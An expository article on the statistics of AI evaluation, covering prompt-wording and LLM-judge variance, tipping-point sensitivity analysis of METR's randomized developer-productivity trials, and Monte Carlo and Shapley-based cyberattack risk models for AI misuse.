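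Not all changes cancel out like this. Romanou and colleagues grouped the changes into four kinds and recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with symbols | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
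| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The variance component for wording depends on which wordings the evaluator samples. An evaluator who tried only paraphrases on Llama 3.1 8B would conclude that wording doesn't matter at all, while one who padded the prompts with quotation marks and blank lines would conclude that it matters more than almost anything else. Both would have done the statistics correctly.

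The figures are probably somewhat too high. They record the worst change of each kind, and Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so chance contributes to the drops. The researchers call their estimate of the variance due to wording an upper bound. They also found that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, which is probably too high as well, since closely matched models can swap places when the same test is run again.

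Some of the sensitivity comes from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The standard automatic method for multiple-choice tests uses the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When a judge read the answers and checked whether they matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation was half a point. With the judge, the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

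A judge isn't always necessary for this. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found that a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's. They also had people check a sample of the answers. Their results fit the distinction between answers and averages. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Gemma-2's average score was steady across 12 templates, but it was either right under all 12 or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of the questions.

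Messing's MMLU analysis contains an even clearer case. One of the five wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the model's replies ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded that wording, but keeping it and marking the unfinished replies wrong would have raised the share of variance related to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

Such failures should count if a company's software expects a single letter, because an essay would then be a problem. If a company instead wants to know how much the model understands, they shouldn't count, and the company should fix the grading before paying for more wordings.

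### Deciding what the result should generalise to

An evaluator therefore has to say which wordings belong to the universe before sampling from it. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, define that universe as the natural ways of asking the same question. In 38 of 56 experiments on small open models, they found that a benchmark's original wording gave a systematically different score from a sample of natural rewordings, by up to 15 points in either direction. Benchmark writers tend to phrase all their questions alike, so adding more questions in the same style doesn't remove the difference.

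In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) vary only typos, line breaks and synonyms in the judge's instructions. They argue that reordering the rubric or reframing the task creates a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. Anand's switch of template would create a new instrument by this standard. An evaluator should choose between such templates on their merits, because averaging a good one with a bad one gives a worse measure than using the good one alone.

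The same question applies to benchmark items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it includes the chance variation in which questions were selected. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

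The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, gives each model an interval based only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. By those intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other differ. When Messing let both the tasks and the software that connects the model to the computer vary, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which gives each question its own difficulty and estimates how much difficulty varies across questions. They tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. It requires more assumptions than a plain average, but if those assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

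Like Wang's method, it separates variation between questions from variation between runs. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some of the models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about formal logic. Their results varied more between runs on the logic questions, and more between questions on the table set. If new questions are hard to get, rerunning the old ones will therefore reduce the error in the logic score more than in the table score.

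### How small a pilot can be

The published percentages don't transfer well. AILuminate and MMLU call for different spending, and on MT-Bench the answer changes with the rubric. Messing's advice is to run a small pilot on the evaluation itself and do the design study with the results:

1. Write down what the conclusion should hold for, such as other items of this kind, other current judges and ordinary rewordings.
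2. Cross the facets on a small scale. With 30 items, four judges, three wordings and two runs, that is 720 gradings per system.
3. Estimate the variance components with a mixed model.
4. Predict the standard error for a range of larger designs, and work out what each would cost.
5. Run the cheapest design that is precise enough for the decision.

When Messing tested this advice, a pilot less than a quarter the size of the full study led to the same general recommendations. A pilot doesn't need to estimate the components precisely, because the evaluator only has to learn which one is largest and roughly by how much.

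A pilot with three judges measures the system×judge component much better than it measures how much judges vary in strictness. The strictness estimate comes from three numbers, which is very weak evidence for a decision about a fixed limit. The system×judge estimate uses every pairing of a system with a judge, so with 42 systems its 95% interval would run from about 0.75 to 1.4 times the estimate. That interval assumes that other judges are about as idiosyncratic as these three, and Anand's weak and outdated judges show that they may not be.

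Reliability is harder to estimate precisely than the error, because it also depends on how much the systems differ. In Anand's data, the smallest detectable gap was known to within about 7%, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate. A pilot report should therefore give the detectable gap first.

The evaluator should also check that each repeat run produces a new reply. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeats were at first exact copies of earlier replies, because the service relaying the requests had stored those replies. Every judge would have looked perfectly consistent. Anand noticed only because the replies carried identification codes.

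When the budget is fixed, Anand's results favour spending almost nothing on repeat runs after the pilot. On MT-Bench, a single run of each item with each judge was best at every budget. The best use of 120 gradings per system was 30 items with four judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 items with ten judges.

### Errors that all the judges share

Everything so far concerns how much judges disagree, but judges can agree and still be wrong. Anand compared language-model judges with three experts who had rated summaries written by 16 systems. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised rank correlation with the experts only from 0.596 to 0.710.

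Averaging over judges sometimes also improves accuracy. Messing used 50 answers about state institutions that nine people had rated for how much they favoured one country or another. Single combinations of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76% of the time on average, and pooling judges and temperatures raised this to 80%.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) found the opposite. Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils later learned. The models agreed with one another more than with expert observers, and their ratings were often negatively related to pupils' learning. The choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the error. Combining the models' ratings made them match pupils' learning less well, both when Hardy and Kim used only unanimous verdicts and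 when they gave more weight to the models that did best on teaching benchmarks.

A bias that every judge shares adds nothing to the variance between them, so no design study will detect it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) checks for shared bias by measuring how strongly the errors of eight judges are correlated, which is possible only where the right answers are known. For the maths lessons, the evidence had to come from the pupils' progress.

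## Developer productivity trials: how large a hidden bias would reverse the result

Sometimes an assumption can't be checked against outside evidence such as the pupils' progress, and no rerun can produce the missing data. An analyst can still work out how large a hidden bias would have to be to reverse the result, then judge whether a bias that large is believable. The smallest departure from an assumption that would reverse the conclusion is called the tipping point. The approach goes back to the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

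### A gene that could explain lung cancer

In a study by Hammond and Horn, smokers got lung cancer 10.73 times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the cause might be a gene that makes people both more likely to smoke and more prone to cancer. A hidden cause linked to both the exposure and the outcome is called a confounder. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke or measure a gene that Fisher hadn't identified.

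In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted in 2009), worked out how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by g. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the gene, then

observed risk ratio = (1 + p₁(g − 1)) / (1 + p₀(g − 1))

As g grows, the right-hand side rises towards p₁/p₀ but never passes it. This gives Cornfield's inequality:

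p₁ / p₀ ≥ observed risk ratio

The gene would therefore have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had it, more than half of smokers would have to have it. By similar reasoning, it would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least 10.73. Anyone defending Fisher's theory now had to argue for a gene that met both conditions, rather than just suggest that a gene might be responsible.

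Even those two conditions are too generous to the gene. A gene 10.73 times as common among smokers explains the whole association only if its effect on cancer is unlimited. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined the two links. If a confounder is at most a times as common among the exposed and multiplies the risk by at most b, it can inflate the risk ratio by no more than

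a × b / (a + b − 1)

This holds for any number of confounders of any kind. With a and b both at 10.73, the limit is 5.63, which still leaves smokers with at least 1.91 times the risk. Setting a equal to b and solving for the strength that explains everything gives the E-value, where RR is the observed risk ratio:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For smoking, the E-value is 10.73 + √(10.73 × 9.73) = 20.95. For the lower end of the 95% interval, 8.02, it is 15.52. A confounder can be weaker than the E-value on one link if it is stronger on the other. For example, a risk ratio of 2.5 has an E-value of 4.44, but a confounder only 3 times as common among the exposed could also explain it if it multiplied the risk by 10.

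Rosenbaum's bounds limit only how strongly a hidden trait is linked to exposure, and assume the worst about its link to the outcome. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains, the analyst sets a number Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which the odds of exposure can differ between two people who look identical in the data. Suppose the exposed person did worse in 16 of 20 matched pairs. If exposure within each pair was a coin toss (Γ = 1), a result at least this lopsided has a 0.6% chance of occurring when exposure does nothing. At Γ = 1.5, the chance could be as high as 5.1%, so a hidden trait that raises the odds of exposure by half could make the result statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

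### What METR's first trial ruled out

METR, which also produces the time horizons, has used randomized trials to measure how AI tools affect software developers' speed. Its first trial found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

If METR had only observed developers choosing when to use AI, the 19% slowdown would be weak evidence that AI slows them down, because they might save AI for difficult tasks. Ding and VanderWeele's formula, which also works for averages of positive quantities such as time, gives an E-value of 1.19 + √(1.19 × 0.19) = 1.67. Difficult tasks could explain the result if they were 1.67 times as common among the AI tasks and took 1.67 times as long as other tasks, which is easy to believe.

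Randomization removes this explanation, apart from chance imbalances. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The trial went like this:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
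2. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developers did the work and reported their times. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. Becker and colleagues compared the logarithms of the times, adjusting for the forecast time without AI.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took 2 hours on average. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Without the adjustment, the average time was 34% longer with AI, partly because the AI group got slightly harder tasks by chance. Developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

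For 27 tasks in this trial, Becker and colleagues did not know how long developers spent on changes after another programmer reviewed the code. The known averages were 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. To test whether the missing times could change the result, they assumed an hour for each missing AI time and zero for each missing no-AI time, then reversed the assumption. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. Both assumptions put a much larger difference between AI and no-AI tasks than the known times show, though they are not strict worst cases, since a task could need more than an hour of changes.

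The trial tested early-2025 tools that are now long out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which missing data were a much bigger problem.

### Why randomization did not save the second trial

The second trial had 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR's update of February 2026 gave these results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
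|---|---|---|
| Original developers, first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Developers had become much less willing to work without AI, and some declined to take part. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

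To see why randomization doesn't fix this, suppose a developer has many tasks. Eight in ten take 2 hours with or without AI. The other two in ten take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If the developer submits every task to the trial and finishes them all, tasks average 2 hours with AI and 5.6 hours without it.

If the developer withholds the long tasks, both groups average 2 hours, so AI appears to make no difference. This is correct for the submitted tasks. Randomization makes the two groups comparable, but it can't make them representative of the withheld tasks.

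If the developer instead submits everything but abandons the long tasks that land in the no-AI group, both averages are again 2 hours. This time the answer is wrong even for the submitted tasks, because the two groups of finished tasks are no longer comparable. METR saw this happen too, including one developer who finished none of the no-AI tasks. In the first trial, developers failed to finish 7 tasks assigned to no AI and 6 assigned to AI. They also deliberately dropped 24 others, for reasons Becker and colleagues judged unrelated to the assignment.

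METR believes AI's true benefit was probably larger than the trial measured, and called the method "now unreliable" in its progress report. Selection was part of the reason, but developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and some produced work of different quality with AI.

### Worst-case bounds for the missing tasks

The published numbers are enough for a rough calculation of what the withheld tasks could do to the result. Let m be the share of a developer's tasks that never entered the trial, and let each ratio be the time with AI divided by the time without. Averaging on the logarithmic scale, as METR's analysis does,

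log(overall ratio) = (1 − m) × log(measured ratio) + m × log(missing ratio)

METR has not published m. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, and each may have withheld only a few. The calculations below are therefore illustrative. They assume the measured effect is correct for the submitted tasks, and they ignore abandoned tasks and developers who refused to join.

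A worst-case bound fills in the missing data with the most extreme values possible, first in one direction and then the other. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a simpler relative of sensitivity analysis. It works well for outcomes with natural limits, such as pass or fail. Task times have no upper limit, so the analyst has to choose one. If AI changes the time by at most a factor of 10 in either direction and 20% of tasks are missing, the new developers' 4% saving could become anything from a 39% saving to a 53% slowdown.

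That range is too wide to be useful. Assuming that AI doesn't slow down the withheld tasks on average narrows it to a saving of between 3% and 39%. This assumption is reasonable because developers withheld those tasks so they could use AI on them, but it is untested because nobody timed the tasks.

Sampling error would also widen the range. If the true effect on submitted tasks is a 9% slowdown, the upper end of the 95% interval, the overall effect could still be a 7% slowdown.

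### The tipping point

Instead of assuming an effect for the missing tasks, the analyst can solve for the one that brings the overall effect to zero:

missing ratio = measured ratio^(−(1 − m) / m)

The table gives the effect AI would need to have on the missing tasks to cancel each measured effect. A larger effect in the same direction would reverse the sign of the overall result.

| Share of tasks missing | First trial, 19% longer | Returning developers, 18% shorter | New developers, 4% shorter | Upper end of both 2026 intervals, 9% longer |
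|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% shorter | 6 times as long | 44% longer | 54% shorter |
| 20% | 50% shorter | 121% longer | 18% longer | 29% shorter |
| 30% | 33% shorter | 59% longer | 10% longer | 18% shorter |
| 50% | 16% shorter | 22% longer | 4% longer | 8% shorter |

If a fifth of tasks are missing, those tasks would have to take 18% longer with AI to cancel the new developers' small time saving. That seems unlikely, because developers held them back when they wanted AI's help. The withheld tasks are therefore unlikely to turn the measured speedup into a slowdown. Chance is a bigger threat to the result, since both 2026 intervals include zero.

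The last column shows how much time AI would need to save on the missing tasks to bring the upper end of the intervals down to zero. With a fifth of tasks missing, the required saving is 29%. Someone who is confident of a saving that large has grounds for concluding that AI speeds these developers up overall, although the trial alone doesn't establish this. Those grounds are weaker than they look, because the calculation treats the saving on missing tasks as known exactly.

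The first trial's estimate of a 19% slowdown is fairly robust to withheld tasks, because AI would have to halve the time on a missing fifth of tasks to cancel it. The estimate's statistical significance is not robust, because the lower end of its interval is a slowdown of only 2%, which a saving of 8% on the missing tasks would cancel.

The answer also depends on how the analyst averages. A logarithmic average gives a 20-hour task the same weight as a 2-hour one. Suppose a developer submits 90 tasks that take 2 hours each without AI, and AI saves 4% on these. The developer also withholds from the trial 10 tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. Across all 100 tasks, the logarithmic average gives a saving of 23%, but total working time falls by 49%. An employer would probably care more about total time, but that figure overstates the saving if the developer would never have done the 20-hour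 tasks without AI.

### Judging whether a bias is too large to believe

A tipping point is useful only to someone who can judge whether a bias that large is plausible, and critics of E-values say researchers often skip this step. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) describes a survey by Blum and colleagues of 87 papers that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific confounder that they had not accounted for, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval. At least a quarter of the papers that called confounding unlikely to matter had an E-value of 1 for the interval, which means that the interval included no effect even without any confounding.

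VanderWeele and Mathur also suspect that researchers report E-values mainly when they are large. They offer no cut-off for "large", because that depends on the subject and on which confounders the study has already adjusted for. If a study hasn't adjusted for several important confounders, even a high E-value is weak evidence. They still think some formal check is better than none. Of 69 comparison papers from the same journals, 52 didn't discuss unmeasured confounding.

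Another criticism is that a threshold gives how strong a confounder would have to be, but not how likely a confounder that strong is. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating the probability that confounding exceeds the threshold. That probability is closer to what a decision-maker needs, but it depends on prior beliefs about an unmeasured factor.

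*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) instead compares the hidden factor with measured ones. Its example is a survey of people from Darfur, in which those injured in attacks on their villages held more pro-peace attitudes. The robustness value is 13.9%, which means that a hidden factor would remove the effect if it explained 13.9% of the otherwise unexplained variation in both injury and attitudes.

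By itself, 13.9% is as hard to judge as an E-value. Gender is a useful comparison because it was probably the strongest influence, within a village, on whom the attackers targeted: they singled out women for sexual violence. A hidden factor as strong as gender would leave at least 77% of the estimated effect. One three times as strong would leave at least 32%, though the result might no longer be statistically significant. A critic who attributes the whole effect to confounding would have to propose a factor more than three times as strong as gender.

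A researcher can make almost any result look robust by comparing the hidden confounder with a weak measured factor. Putting the measured factor's apparent strength directly into the formula can also mislead, because leaving out the confounder distorts that apparent strength. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and a hidden confounder exactly as strong as the measured factor. Using the apparent strength directly reduced the false estimate only from 0.5 to 0.31, while their corrected bound reduced it to zero.

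In METR's trials, the obvious measured factor to compare a hidden bias with is how much time a developer expected AI to save. In the first trial, AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least a third. If the effect on those tasks was about zero, and the tasks developers didn't submit were similar, including the missing tasks would shrink the 19% slowdown but not reverse it. If a fifth of tasks were missing, they could cancel the slowdown only if they differed from the submitted tasks by five times as much, on the logarithmic scale, as the high-forecast tasks differed from the average. A reversal therefore looks unlikely for the tools of early 2025.

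The same check works less well for the second trial. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the submitted tasks include fewer of the extreme cases needed for comparison.

### Which assumption each new design removes

METR listed several ways to replace or change the trial. Each deals with a different part of the selection problem:

| Proposed change | Assumption it removes or weakens | Assumption that remains |
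|---|---|---|
| Give developers fixed tasks | Submitted tasks resemble withheld ones | The fixed tasks resemble real work |
| Assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing | Submitted tasks resemble withheld ones, in part | Developers who accept a possible ban on AI resemble those who refuse |
| Run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Refusals and withheld tasks don't matter | The remaining refusals don't matter |
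| Study records of ordinary work | Developers will agree to work without AI | Tasks done with AI are comparable to those done without it |

Fixed tasks remove the problem of withheld tasks most completely, because developers no longer choose which tasks are randomized. But METR's first trial was more realistic than earlier experiments because it used developers' own tasks. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would keep the real tasks, but METR expects more people to refuse to take part. It would also be less precise, because a trial like the second one would randomize 57 developers instead of more than 800 tasks.

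Studies based on records of ordinary work don't require anyone to give up AI, but they are again open to Fisher's kind of objection. If the records showed that tasks took 18% less time with AI, the E-value would be only about 1.74. Developers could produce that result just by using AI more often on easier tasks.

A smaller change would be to ask developers to list every task, including those they don't want to submit, so that METR could estimate m. It could then offer much higher pay for a random sample of the withheld tasks and toss a coin for those too. If developers accepted the offer and finished the tasks, even a few dozen results would replace the least certain number in the calculation with a measurement.

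## Cyberattack risk models: which uncertain input matters most

Anyone estimating the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks has to multiply several uncertain numbers, because criminals don't report how many attacks they attempt or how often they fail.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built risk models for nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They warn against using their dollar figures for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can see exactly where they disagree.

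### From a benchmark score to an annual loss

Each risk model multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the baseline without AI is 10 criminal groups × 200 attempts × a 0.064 probability of success × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step of an attack, because a failure at any step stops it.

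These inputs are uncertain. For example, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts a year with three rough calculations, which gave 150 based on a group's capacity for work, 350 based on past ransoms, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

They then estimated what AI adds:

1. They ranked the tasks in two hacking benchmarks by difficulty. Cybench has 40 tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
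2. Experts estimated each factor for attackers whose AI system could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them.
3. Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers.
4. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times, which is called Monte Carlo sampling, produced a distribution of annual losses.

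The resulting spread describes doubt about the average annual loss. It doesn't describe how much losses vary from one year to the next.

Murray and colleagues did this for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

### Which factor drives the increase

With the AI of October 2025, estimated losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues divided the change among the four factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The analyst switches the factors from their baseline values to their AI values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each factor makes.

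When an analyst measures each input's effect in dollars, the result depends on the order in which the inputs are changed. Suppose AI raises the number of ransomware groups by half, doubles their chance of success, raises the damage by a quarter and doesn't change the number of attempts. The annual loss rises from $102 million to $384 million, or 3.75 times the original. Raising the number of groups adds $51 million if it comes first and $128 million if it comes last.

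On a logarithmic scale it adds ln(1.5), or 0.41, in either position. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a factor contributes the same amount in every order and there is nothing to average:

Shapley value of a factor = log(value with AI / baseline value)

In this example, the chance of success accounts for 52% of the increase, the number of groups for 31% and the damage for 17%. Murray and colleagues calculate shares in the same way, except that they divide by the sum of the absolute values, so a factor that falls gets a negative share. The shares don't show how large the total change is, so a factor can account for 90% of an increase that is too small to matter.

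No single factor drove the increase across the nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be irrelevant in another, or even reduce the estimated loss. The number of attempts was not the largest contributor in any scenario.

Estimated losses fell below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Some of the reduction probably comes from how the estimates were made. The estimators for these scenarios were language models playing experts, and they gave reasons to expect little help or even some harm to attackers from current AI tools, which can slow attackers down and mislead them. But the estimators also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average by itself.

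For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues calculate the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely number is 10 and the range is 2 to 100, the mean is 23.7. If an estimator raises the most likely number to 12 but narrows the range to 5–19, the mean falls to 12, and the expected loss halves even though the most likely number rose by a fifth. The two declines are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

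### Which factor the uncertainty comes from

A factor can explain all of an increase in risk without explaining any of the uncertainty. Suppose AI is certain to triple the number of attackers but has no effect on the damage per attack, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The number of attackers then accounts for all of the increase, and the damage per attack accounts for all of the uncertainty. A company needs the first result to decide what to defend, and a researcher needs the second to decide what to measure.

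Murray and colleagues ran a separate analysis of uncertainty using the Borgonovo index. To calculate it, the analyst fixes one factor at a particular value, compares the resulting distribution of losses with the original, and averages the difference over all the values the factor could take. The four factors contributed about equally, and fixing any one of them left much of the uncertainty.

No single study would narrow the estimate much. Suppose four independent factors each have a variance of 0.5 on the natural-log scale. The upper end of the 90% range for their product is then about 105 times the lower end. Learning one factor exactly would still leave a ratio of about 56.

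Sobol indices are a more common way to divide up uncertainty. They split the variance of a result Y among its inputs, and each input X has two main indices:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | every input except X]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X] is the average result when X has a known value. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned X. The total index is the share that would remain if the analyst learned everything except X. The difference between the two indices is the part of X's influence that depends on the values of other inputs. If the total index is zero, the analyst can set X to any plausible value without affecting the result.

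Every pair, triple and larger group of inputs also has an index. A model with k inputs has 2ᵏ − 1 indices in all, which is 15 for four inputs and 1,023 for ten. *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) gives the number of indices as the reason Homma and Saltelli introduced the total index, which captures all of an input's interactions in one number.

Estimating both main indices for all k inputs usually takes N(k + 2) model runs. The analyst draws two independent sets of N random values for each input and runs the model on both sets. Then, for each input, the analyst copies the first set, replaces that input's values with those from the second set, and runs the model again. According to *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022), adding the indices for pairs raises the total to N(2k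 + 2) runs.

With N at 10,000, a model with four factors needs 60,000 runs, which a computer can do quickly when each run only multiplies four numbers. But *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) notes that halving the error takes four times as many runs. When each run takes a lot of computation, analysts often fit a faster approximation to a small number of runs and sample from that instead.

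### A worked example with three factors

Suppose a loss is the product of three independent lognormal factors, with variances of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.25 on the natural-log scale. These add up to 1.5, so the standard deviation of the log loss is 1.22 and the loss's 90% range spans a factor of e^(2 × 1.645 × 1.22), or about 56.

| What someone learns exactly | Remaining log-variance | Remaining 90% range |
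|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 56-fold |
| The first factor | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| The second factor | 1.25 | 40-fold |
| The second and third factors | 1.0 | 27-fold |

Learning the exact value of the first factor would narrow the range more than learning the exact values of both others. Studies rarely eliminate uncertainty completely, but one that only halved the first factor's variance would narrow the range to 27-fold, the same as perfect studies of both smaller factors.

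The indices also depend on the scale. On the log scale the factors add, so each factor's first-order and total indices are equal, at 67% for the first factor and 17% for each of the others. In dollars, the first factor has a first-order index of 49% and a total index of 81%, while each of the others has 8% and 28%. The three first-order indices add up to 66%, and the remaining 34% of the variance comes from interactions, because a very large loss usually requires several factors to be high at once.

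When losses are measured in dollars, a few enormous ones can also dominate the variance. This is one reason to prefer an index that compares whole distributions, like the one Murray and colleagues used. The choice doesn't always matter, though. Borgonovo calculated both kinds of index for the stock-ordering formula, and the three inputs came out in the same order.

### Factors that rise and fall together

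The worked example assumes that the factors are independent, but in cyberattacks they probably aren't, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current risk models assume independence, usually without justification.

In the published baseline for ransomware, the uncertainty in the overall chance of success depends heavily on whether the steps' chances of success vary together. Nine steps have an uncertain chance of success, and the 90% ranges for the three least certain run from 20–25% to 90%. The top of the 90% range for overall success is roughly 12 times the bottom if the nine chances are independent, but nearly 400 times the bottom (0.1% to 43%) if they all rise and fall together.

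The steps are presumably partly dependent on each other. Murray and colleagues allow for some of this dependence by taking all the values in a draw from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high losses. They also make the estimates depend on benchmark scores, which links the steps to the AI system's general ability.

The rest is hard to model. Ten factors have 45 pairwise correlations, and Jackson and colleagues point out that estimating them could add more uncertainty than it removes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables depend on which, with a probability table for each variable. The network can include defences as well as attacks, but its tables can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex.

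### Replacing the experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave their estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so they covered only that one. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

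Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so comparing their estimates changes only the experts. On the chance of success at each step, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never differed by more than 15%. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, they were up to 70% lower. Lowering two quantities by 70% each reduces their product 11-fold, and the estimates of total risk sometimes differed by more than tenfold.

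The choice of experts is therefore a bigger source of uncertainty than many of the inputs. The ranges for the other eight scenarios don't include this uncertainty, because they come from one language model.

It probably affects the attribution as well. The human experts expected much larger increases in quantities and about the same increases in probabilities, so their estimates would attribute more of the extra risk to quantities. To test for this, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when the estimates come from a different source. A stable order would make a risk model more useful for setting priorities even if the dollar figures disagreed, though it wouldn't prove that the model is accurate.

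The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Human estimates became more spread out, with more extreme high values, as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern, even though the effects of an AI system that doesn't exist yet should be harder to predict.

Using many different language models might not restore the missing disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared language models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, and the middle 90% of researchers from 0% to 70%. The models' close agreement may reflect similar training more than good evidence.

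The tenfold gap measures how much the result depends on the choice of experts, but it doesn't show which group to trust, because nobody knows the true values. The humans were a small group of volunteers, and some of their answers were odd. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

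### A 2026 model and a fixed limit

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the extra harm from releasing an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They compare it with a reference level of $1 billion a year, borrowed loosely from a California law about single incidents. Their model also multiplies attempts, success and damage, but they use single values for the inputs and leave Monte Carlo sampling for later. They change one assumption at a time:

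| Assumption | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central case: release through a public interface | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1,000 billion a year | $135.8 billion |
| AI-assisted defence prevents 75% of the extra harm from common, low-skill attacks | $30.7 billion |
| Anyone can download the system | $135.8 billion |
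| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access only for vetted users | $0.32 billion |

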